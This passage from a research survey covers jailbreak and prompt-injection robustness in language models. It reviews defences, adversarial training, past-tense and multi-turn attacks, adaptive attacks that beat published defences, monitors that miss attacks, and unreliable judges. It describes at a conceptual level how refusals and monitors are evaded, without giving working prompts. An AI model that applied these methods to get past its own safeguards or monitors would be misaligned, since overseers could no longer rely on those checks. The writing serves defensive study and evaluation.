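The clearest individual change is Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with self-denoising, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help this model refuse. Phi-4's figure rose from 24% to 36% with the same defence, but the rise was not statistically significant. Of the 600 self-denoising runs, 43 ended in errors, which makes these figures less certain.

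Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM is statistically significant by the usual standard (p of about 0.03), but the researchers did not correct for making 30 comparisons between models and defences. They suspect, but did not test, that random characters disturbed the wording Phi-4's refusals depended on.

The erase-and-check column suggests how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to the defence. A filter can block a prompt but cannot make a model comply with one it would otherwise refuse, yet DeepSeek's rate rose from zero to 11%. Random sampling, errors by the judge or details of the test set-up must account for the rise. Similarly, a filter that tests perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, never flagged a prompt, but the measured rate on Gemma still rose from zero to 5%.

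Erase-and-check did no better when it removed more text. The mean success rate was 13.16% whether the program erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and all versions of any one prompt got the same verdict. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for attacks whose effect is spread through the whole text, because cutting from the end never uncovers a plain harmful request.

They also tested attacks that spread a harmful goal over four turns, while a monitor checked the conversation after each turn. Attacks succeeded in 42.10% of these conversations and in 75.7% of those with DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt. The monitor missed 87.9% of the successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak occurred. They did not test the same conversations without the monitor, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

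The prompts were already in circulation or written without a particular defence in mind, so attackers who adapted to the defences might have done better. The audit also did not measure how often the smoothing defences made models refuse harmless requests.

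## How far trained robustness carries over to new attacks

A new attack can differ from those used in training in at least four ways. The attacker may run the same search for longer, use another search method, put the adversarial text in another part of the prompt, or write it in another form, such as fluent prose instead of gibberish or a conversation instead of a single message. How well robustness transfers to the new attack depends heavily on which of these has changed.

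Many comparisons change several features of the attack at once. For example, R2D2 resisted GCG far better than it resisted PAIR, but the two attacks differ in both how they search and the kind of text they produce. Howe and colleagues varied the length of the search, the attack method and the position of the adversarial text separately, so their experiments on classifiers are the clearest evidence on those three factors.

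### The classifiers and their training

The researchers used two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so differences between them mostly reflect size. The classifiers built from them had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and the researchers adversarially trained its versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

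The six tasks were to recognise spam, label film reviews as positive or negative, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the input and succeeded if the model misclassified an input it had previously classified correctly.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

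Each round of adversarial training went as follows:

1. The program ran GCG against the current model to produce 200 new attacked examples, and added them to a pool.
2. It drew 1,000 examples from the pool and from 20,000 unaltered ones. At most 800 came from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and those that caused a high loss.
3. It trained the model on these 1,000 examples.

The search grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because short searches rarely beat a model that had already been through several rounds. Attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and further training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

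### A longer search

Howe and colleagues then attacked the trained models with 128 steps of GCG, twice the longest search used in training. Models of every size kept much of their robustness. On the spam task, a small amount of adversarial training reduced the success rate of an attack on Pythia from about half to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of the computing power of the model's original training.

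More searching still helps the attacker, though. For classifiers without adversarial training, the researchers fitted the success rate ρ to the attacker's computing power κ with the formula

log₁₀[ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a × log₁₀ κ + b.

When the attack success rate ρ is small, it is roughly proportional to κ^a, where κ is the attacker's computing power. If a were 0.5, an attacker who used four times as much computing power would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%. More searching raises the success rate at every point on the curve. The success rate against the adversarially trained models also rose smoothly with computing power, but it started lower.

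The benefit of extra queries varies greatly between attacks on chat models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares each attack's success rate on a single try with its success rate over its full query budget. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the success rate of an attack listed as "Adaptive" rose from 11.9% to 44.0%, while that of DSN rose only from 1.7% to 2.0%.

### A different search method

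BEAST, like GCG, adds a string to the end of the input. It builds the string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates, and needs no gradients. Training against GCG made models of every size much more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to how robust they had become to GCG. The gains had not levelled off by the end of training.

This transfer was from a strong attack to a weaker one, and Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with lighter settings than its inventors had used. Transfer from a weak attack to a stronger one was poor. When they trained models on strings of random tokens, GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less. They suspect that small models had learned a crude rule for spotting odd endings, which was enough to stop some attacks, while larger models needed more sophisticated examples to improve.

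A defender who trains against a strong search gets some protection from weaker searches that produce similar text, but no assurance against stronger searches invented later.

### A different place in the prompt

The next test moved the GCG string away from the end of the input. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task. Smaller models improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving.

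This training did not reliably protect Pythia models of any size against attacks that place the string at the beginning. The evidence here is weaker because the researchers trained and tested each model only once. These attacks take much more computation because the program cannot reuse calculations from text before the string.

How well robustness carries over depends on the task as well as the model's size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, resisted adversarial strings placed late in the text when classifying spam, but not in the harder task of choosing the more harmless conversation.

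An attacker can usually choose where in a prompt to put an attack string, so robustness to strings at the end helps little if one at the beginning works. Developers can train on different positions, as Meta SecAlign's developers did with planted instructions. But they cannot vary every feature of an attack, and even GPT-5.6 was much less robust on some of GPT-Red's held-out tests than on others.

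### How much computing power each side needs

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both use more computing power. For each model size, they measured how much computing power GCG needed to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. They then plotted the attacker's computing power against the defender's on logarithmic scales.

On such a plot, a slope of 1 means that the attacker must double its compute whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. Every measured slope was below 1. If the slope were 0.5, the attacker would need only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much compute when the defender doubled its own, and 10 times as much when the defender used 100 times as much. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

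Attacks on larger models took more computing power for a given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues as models grow, an attack will eventually take more computing power than the defence. A defender would reach that point by moving to larger models, since more training on the same model always increases the attacker's advantage.

The defender's total covers all of the adversarial training, which protects every later use of the model, while the attacker's total covers a search on a single input, at a success rate of only 2%. An attacker who needs many successes has to repeat the search, and one who needs a particular input to work may have to spend much more on it.

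It is risky to extend these trends to chat models. A spam filter has two possible answers and a clear notion of error, unlike a chat model. The attacks in these experiments also only added a string, while a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request. The researchers did find that larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 resisted GCG better on harmful requests, but those models had only their developer's safety training, so the result doesn't show how the attacker's compute compares with the defender's. Larger models are also more useful to attackers.

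Defenders could also be better off than the curves suggest. Howe and colleagues note that searching over hidden activations, which takes less compute, might change the slopes, and that developers combine adversarial training with other safeguards.

### The same request in the past tense

Attacks that reword a request in another kind of language can be much simpler than search-based attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

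GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, complied with 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, but a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. The table shows results for five of the models. GPT-4 judged the replies except in the last column, where Llama 3 70B did.

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, second judge |
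|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% | 56% |

The rates depend heavily on the judge, but they rose sharply for most models under both judges. With GPT-4 as judge, R2D2 was the easiest model to break in both tenses, even though it had been trained on thousands of GCG prompts. Its training against token strings had given it little protection against a change of tense.

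GPT-4o shows the same contrast between old and new attacks. According to the second judge, GCG strings made for another model succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% against GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests rephrased in the past tense. Its developer had evidently dealt with the known attack, whether on purpose or not, without making the model more robust in general.

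OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, were also vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. The attack succeeded 78% of the time against o1-preview and 84% against o1-mini, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the replies were too general to help an attacker much.

Developers can close a gap like this once they know about it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of half of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. They mixed these examples with different amounts of ordinary conversation and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

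| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The protection extended to harmful requests that the model had not seen in training, but the test used the same kind of rewording as the training. Stopping the attack completely also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that more data would improve this trade-off.

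### Rewording on newer models

A year later, rephrasing requests in the past tense still worked on several leading models. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models on 60 forbidden questions, each altered in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks, including well-known role-play prompts, but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted the past tense better and failed mainly on encoded text, a few translations and some combined attacks. The past tense worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

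Some of these failures are debatable. In one of OpenAI's examples, when asked how people had promoted racism in the past, Claude Opus 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and discriminatory lending, all of which appear in history books. OpenAI also found that its automatic judge made many errors, especially on the two Claude models.

In December 2025, Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three newer models on 60 harmful requests about matters such as fraud and exam cheating in West Africa. They wrote each request in English and Hausa and in several tenses. These are the success rates in English:

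| Model | Present tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% |

The past tense made every model more likely to comply. But the models answered many of the requests without it, which suggests that the set is milder than the one from 2024, and a question about how students used to cheat may deserve an answer. So the rates are not comparable with those for GPT-4o. Translation had less consistent effects. Translating the present-tense requests into Hausa raised the success rate on GPT-5.1 to 70.0% and lowered it on Claude Opus 4.5 to 51.7%.

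The weakness has also appeared in image generators. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, obtained forbidden pictures from GPT-Image-2 and a recent Gemini model by framing requests as historical and adjusting the framing after refusals. The paper gives inconsistent success rates, so it is unclear how often the method works.

A broader test of more recent chat models found much lower attack success rates. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The fixed templates in the table include encodings and role-play. The attacker model wrote the persuasive rewordings without feedback from the target, whereas TAP's prompts were written with such feedback.

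| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Old templates had almost stopped working, but prompts written for each request still sometimes succeeded. Persuasion was 18 times as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1 as against the older Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic has not published its training data for these models, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the attacks the training covered.

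### Human attackers in conversation

A conversation lets the attacker change approach after a refusal. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack models in order to find their weaknesses, to test this on four defences. All four protected versions of Llama 3 8B:

- Circuit breakers.
- The targeted latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues.
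- DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful reply.
- Cygnet, a commercial system that also uses circuit breakers.

The red-teamers could only type messages and choose how random the replies should be. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request. Human reviewers checked each apparent success, which counted only if GPT-4o then also classified the reply as harmful. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked.

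| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (its developers' tests) | 70.4% |

Latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of GCG to 2.9% and PAIR to 5.8% in this test, but human attackers still succeeded on three quarters of the requests. The automated results also ranked the defences incorrectly. Cygnet looked stronger than ordinary circuit breakers against automated attacks but was weaker against people, though its automated results came from a different set-up.

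Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, with the models' replies and the most sensitive material removed. They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. People recovered the missing knowledge on a share of questions 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined, but they took more time than the other tests allowed.

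The attacks compared here differ in more than the number of messages. The human attackers were skilled, could try several ideas and had help from colleagues if they failed. Li and colleagues warn against treating the two columns as a direct contest. About 92% of the successful attacks on the four defences took more than one message, but the red-teamers had no reason to limit themselves to one.

*M2S* (2025) condensed the published attack conversations into single prompts and tried both forms on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The single prompts succeeded more often than the original conversations. Some tactics worked only in conversation, but much of the attacks' strength evidently came from what people wrote rather than from spreading it over several messages.

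### Newer models in conversation

Automated attackers can now hold conversations of this kind. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes one that tried 100 harmful requests on ten very large models. Of these requests, 79 succeeded against at least eight models, and only three failed against five or more.

A model can do fairly well when the human conversations from 2024 are replayed and still be easy to break with newer attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested five models on both those conversations and a newer collection of multi-turn attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, the newer attacks' success rate on a single attempt was more than 30 percentage points higher. With ten attempts per request, they succeeded more than 78% of the time on every model, according to the stricter of two judges.

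Evidence on the 2026 models from the largest developers is sparse. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker broke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. Three of the four successes came on the attacker's first message. Five conversations per model are too few to compare the models' robustness reliably.

*PsychJail* (2026), which trained an attacker to persuade models over up to five messages, found a similar pattern in a much larger test. On each of its four target models, at least half of the successes came on the first message. This is partly because the training rewarded early success, but it also fits the finding that conversations keep their effect when condensed.

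Xander Davies leads a team that has tested models from most of the leading developers, including GPT-5, for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that get harmful and accurate answers across many questions. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team found one in every system it tested, although dedicated engineering had made them significantly harder to find in the best-defended systems.

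## Testing defences with attackers who adapt

In tests by Li and colleagues, people who could read each reply and change their approach often beat defences that had largely withstood automated attacks. Many developers give attackers much less freedom when they test a defence. Nasr and colleagues report that it has become common to replay a fixed set of prompts that worked on older models.

### Lower and upper bounds

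If a fixed list of attacks breaks a model on 5% of requests, an attacker with the same list will succeed about as often, and one with better attacks may succeed far more often. Provided the judge does not count failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, but developers need an upper bound to claim that a defence works.

Only a certificate gives an upper bound on how often attacks can succeed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks and certificates as bounding a model's true robustness from opposite sides. The two bounds were close for the film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues. Its accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions must lie between 74.2%, the share of reviews with certificates, and 75%, the share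 classified correctly under attack.

For chat models, the gap between the attack success rate measured in tests and the proven upper bound is usually very large. No certificate covers every way of rewording a harmful request, so the only proven upper bound on a jailbreaker's success is 100%. Tests can include role-play, conversation and other attacks that certificates leave out, but they can't show that untried attacks would fail.

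### How image defences hid their gradients

Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defences, mostly for image classifiers, that later researchers bypassed. Many of these defences made the gradient useless but left damaging changes to the input possible. An attack such as PGD follows the gradient to find a damaging change, so it stalls even when one is close by. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel rarely alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, but the classifier may still be as easy to fool as before.

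Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference that were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making gradients unusable. To attack these, they replaced the steps that blocked gradients with smooth approximations when computing gradients. If a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which did not hide its gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack on small colour photographs, close to what its developers had reported.

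Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for whether an attack's search is stuck. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, as should an attacker with full access compared with one without it. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. This last check is hard to apply to chat models. Schwinn and colleagues note that even attackers with no limit on their changes often failed without considerable manual work, so a failed attack may only mean that the search was weak.

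Developers can also hide a defence's weaknesses unintentionally. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that developers want to reduce the true worst-case risk but can measure only what a particular attack finds. If they choose models by that measure, they may pick ones that make the attack's search harder without reducing the true risk. Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several then-recent defences to nearly zero.

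By 2020, nearly all developers of new image defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they selected, using only known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting an attack cannot be automated.

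### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied this lesson to twelve defences for language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on attack data, some used a separate filter, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed from four families of search:

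- Gradient search over tokens, as in GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model learned to write attacks on the defended system. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts for up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers, in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. The three defences trained on attack data did no better than the rest. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time. Evolutionary search raised this to 96%.

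The researchers also ran a fixed attack and the evolutionary search on models with no added defence. They included Meta SecAlign in this group because its defence is part of the model's training. The median leaves out cases that the search never broke.

| Model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
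| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, but the search succeeded in three quarters of cases.

Nasr and colleagues make an exception for adversarial training that searches for new attacks inside the training loop. They accept that this method has produced meaningful robustness, mainly on images, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. None of the three trained defences in their study worked this way, so the results do not show how R2D2 or training on perturbed embeddings would have performed. OpenAI's self-play training with GPT-Red is a later attempt to search a wider range of attacks.

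### Breaking a defence once and breaking it cheaply

Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They assumed that attackers had large computing budgets and knew how the defence worked, as is standard in security research. This is a fair way to test a claim of robustness, but a company choosing a defence also needs to know how much harder the defence makes an attack.

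The median attack on Meta SecAlign needed 37 queries, compared with 14 for the model it was built from. The extra queries are a small obstacle for an attacker who can practise on a private copy, as anyone can when a model's weights are public. They matter more if every failed attempt risks exposing the attacker.

Single attempts by people often failed. In one contest scenario, between 1% and 3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 when it was protected by MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice to detect planted instructions. The researchers also compared the participants with evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. As a group, the participants beat all 29, while the search beat 69%, but this compares many people with one run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best beat 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

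The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it had full knowledge.

The results cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers used different tests and attacks for different defences. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. A defence that lowers the attack success rate may also make the system less useful. PIGuard, a filter, limited the search attack's success rate to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro but reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

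The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks depends on the attacker and the model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest attack of each type on a range of prompt-injection defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues found a much larger gap for Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often in both studies.

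### Stronger attackers in 2026

Adaptive attacks also go out of date. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks saved from Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Siren, the only adaptive attacker they found that others can download and rerun, very rarely succeeded even against older models.

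The Google DeepMind researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts as they search. It found working injections against even the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell sharply as the attacker became more capable.

Kurakin and colleagues also avoided having to judge harm. Each of their 100 scenarios has a target action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs while the agent books a tutoring session. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Most of the target actions are harmless, so a model cannot pass the test just by recognising danger. A successful attack is therefore not necessarily a security breach, although they argue that attackers could chain harmless steps into a harmful whole. They tested Gemini without the protections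 that Google runs outside the model.

### When the judge is wrong

Jailbreak tests usually need a judge, and a long search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, with independent errors. After 100 attempts at one request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, even if the model never produced anything harmful. The measured success rate is then no longer a lower bound on the true rate.

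The search may also find ways to exploit the scoring rule. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its score against StruQ through simple repetition, which was weak evidence of how well the defence worked. They checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judges' errors on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. One automatic judge first selected replies it considered harmful. People then reviewed 6,642 of these and rated 5,205 harmless. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A panel of judges did not solve the problem, because the judges often agreed on the wrong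 answer.

These judges would have been much more accurate on a sample of all replies, because plain refusals are easy to classify and the first judge had already removed most of them. But many tests count a request as broken as soon as the judge flags one reply, so errors on flagged replies matter most. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request before counting it as broken.

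The choice of judge can also change which model looks safest. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models. With a judge based on a list of refusal phrases, the attack success rate was 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest of the seven. With a language model judging the content of the replies, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B was the second most robust. It was the most robust, at 0.4%, when only fully harmful replies counted as successes.

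Most of the difference arose because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the judge missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed jailbreaks were such refusals, and removing them lowers its jailbreak rate to about 21%. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated either judge against human labels, so the second ranking is also provisional.

### Simpler tests or more measures

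Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler goals to avoid much of this uncertainty. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful attack exists, and could check whether a search had found it without having to judge whether the output was harmful. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend testing one type of harm at a time, using open models that do not change, and sharing standard code and leaderboards.

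Such tests would make it much easier to compare search methods, but they could miss important weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people, not automated searches, found that rewording a request in the past tense could jailbreak leading models. Publishing attackers lets others repeat a test, but criminals could use them too. Kurakin and colleagues say that most developers of adaptive attackers withhold their code or models for this reason.

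Xu and colleagues prefer adding measures to simplifying the goal. They want researchers to report how often an attack succeeds, whether it works again on a second run, and whether it transfers to other models. In their tests, these additional measures often contradicted conclusions drawn from success rates alone.

### Iterative attacks on frontier models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first released in June 2026 and later extended, combined adaptive attacks with a strict panel of judges. The iterative attacks PAIR and TAP still worked on the Claude models, although fixed obfuscation had nearly stopped working. PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of the requests tried against Claude Opus 4.8.

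The TAP search was only three rounds deep, and the panel reviewed only replies that a first judge had flagged. A more persistent attacker would probably do better. On the other hand, Franco tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a company may add to its product.

The ranking of the models depends on how many of the five judges must agree. These are the success rates for TAP and persuasive rewording combined:

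| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on the rule. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

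Fable 5 led under TAP largely because it often gave no answer. Across both attacks, it returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered TAP attempts, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Persuasive rewording showed a clearer difference, succeeding in 0.7% of answered attempts against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

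## Explanations for the failure to generalise

R2D2 was trained on gibberish strings and remained vulnerable to requests in the past tense, and defences that withstood automated attacks often failed against people in conversation. Researchers have offered several explanations for these failures. The training prompts may cover too little of natural language, or models may share weaknesses that training against attacks on one model does not address. New jailbreaks may combine tricks that developers have defended against only one at a time. Safety training may also generalise to fewer kinds of input than a model's other abilities do. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice about what to train on.

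### Poor coverage of language

Hu and colleagues distinguish two versions of the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise. Let ℓ(x, y) be the worst-case loss on a prompt x and response y. The population robust risk is the average of this loss over q, the distribution of natural prompts and responses:

R_pop = E_((x, y) from q) [ ℓ(x, y) ].

For jailbreaks, they count only pairs with a harmful response. Nobody can compute this average, so developers minimise the empirical robust risk, which is the average over the n examples they have:

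R_emp = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i).

The measured risk can be too low because the search misses the most damaging perturbation of a training prompt, or because the training prompts are unrepresentative. Suppose 30% of harmful requests are blunt commands, the training set contains only such commands, and the worst-case loss is 0.1 on commands and 2 on all other requests. The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.43. A better search around the commands would not reveal the difference. Hu and colleagues argue that research on language models has concentrated on the search and neglected the data.

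Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), dates from February 2026. It works backwards from harmful replies to the prompts that would naturally lead to them. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also take a fixed reply and write the prompt. The researchers proceeded as follows:

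1. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, the diffusion model wrote 1,000 prompts to fit a compliant reply.
2. The researchers tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies. This gave 1,600 prompts in total.
3. They applied continuous adversarial training (CAT) to these prompts. They set no practical limit on the size of the perturbations and restricted only the number of search steps.

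They also proved a bound. Let R_diff be the robust risk on prompts from the diffusion model. Then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. The fidelity assumption is that the diffusion model's prompts for a given reply differ from natural ones by at most ε on average, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1. If ε is 1, the bound is 10, which is no help because two risks between −5 and 5 can never differ by more than that.

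Nobody has measured ε, because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. The training also departs from the theorem. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 changes their distribution, and the loss has no fixed maximum because Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that the original version of CAT had placed on it. Even a perfect diffusion model would leave a gap, because population risk is an average over natural prompts and attackers can choose unnatural ones. An attacker can also send the same prompt every time, even if it makes up only a billionth of natural language and so hardly affects the average.

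The experiments used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another test set. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The attack with diffusion prompts tried 1,024 prompts per request. The "any attack" column also includes 1,000 repetitions of the plain request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
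|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

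DAT was far more robust than the other methods in the worst case and answered as many harmless requests as CAT. The high figure for circuit breakers on harmless requests is not comparable, because their training included XSTest.

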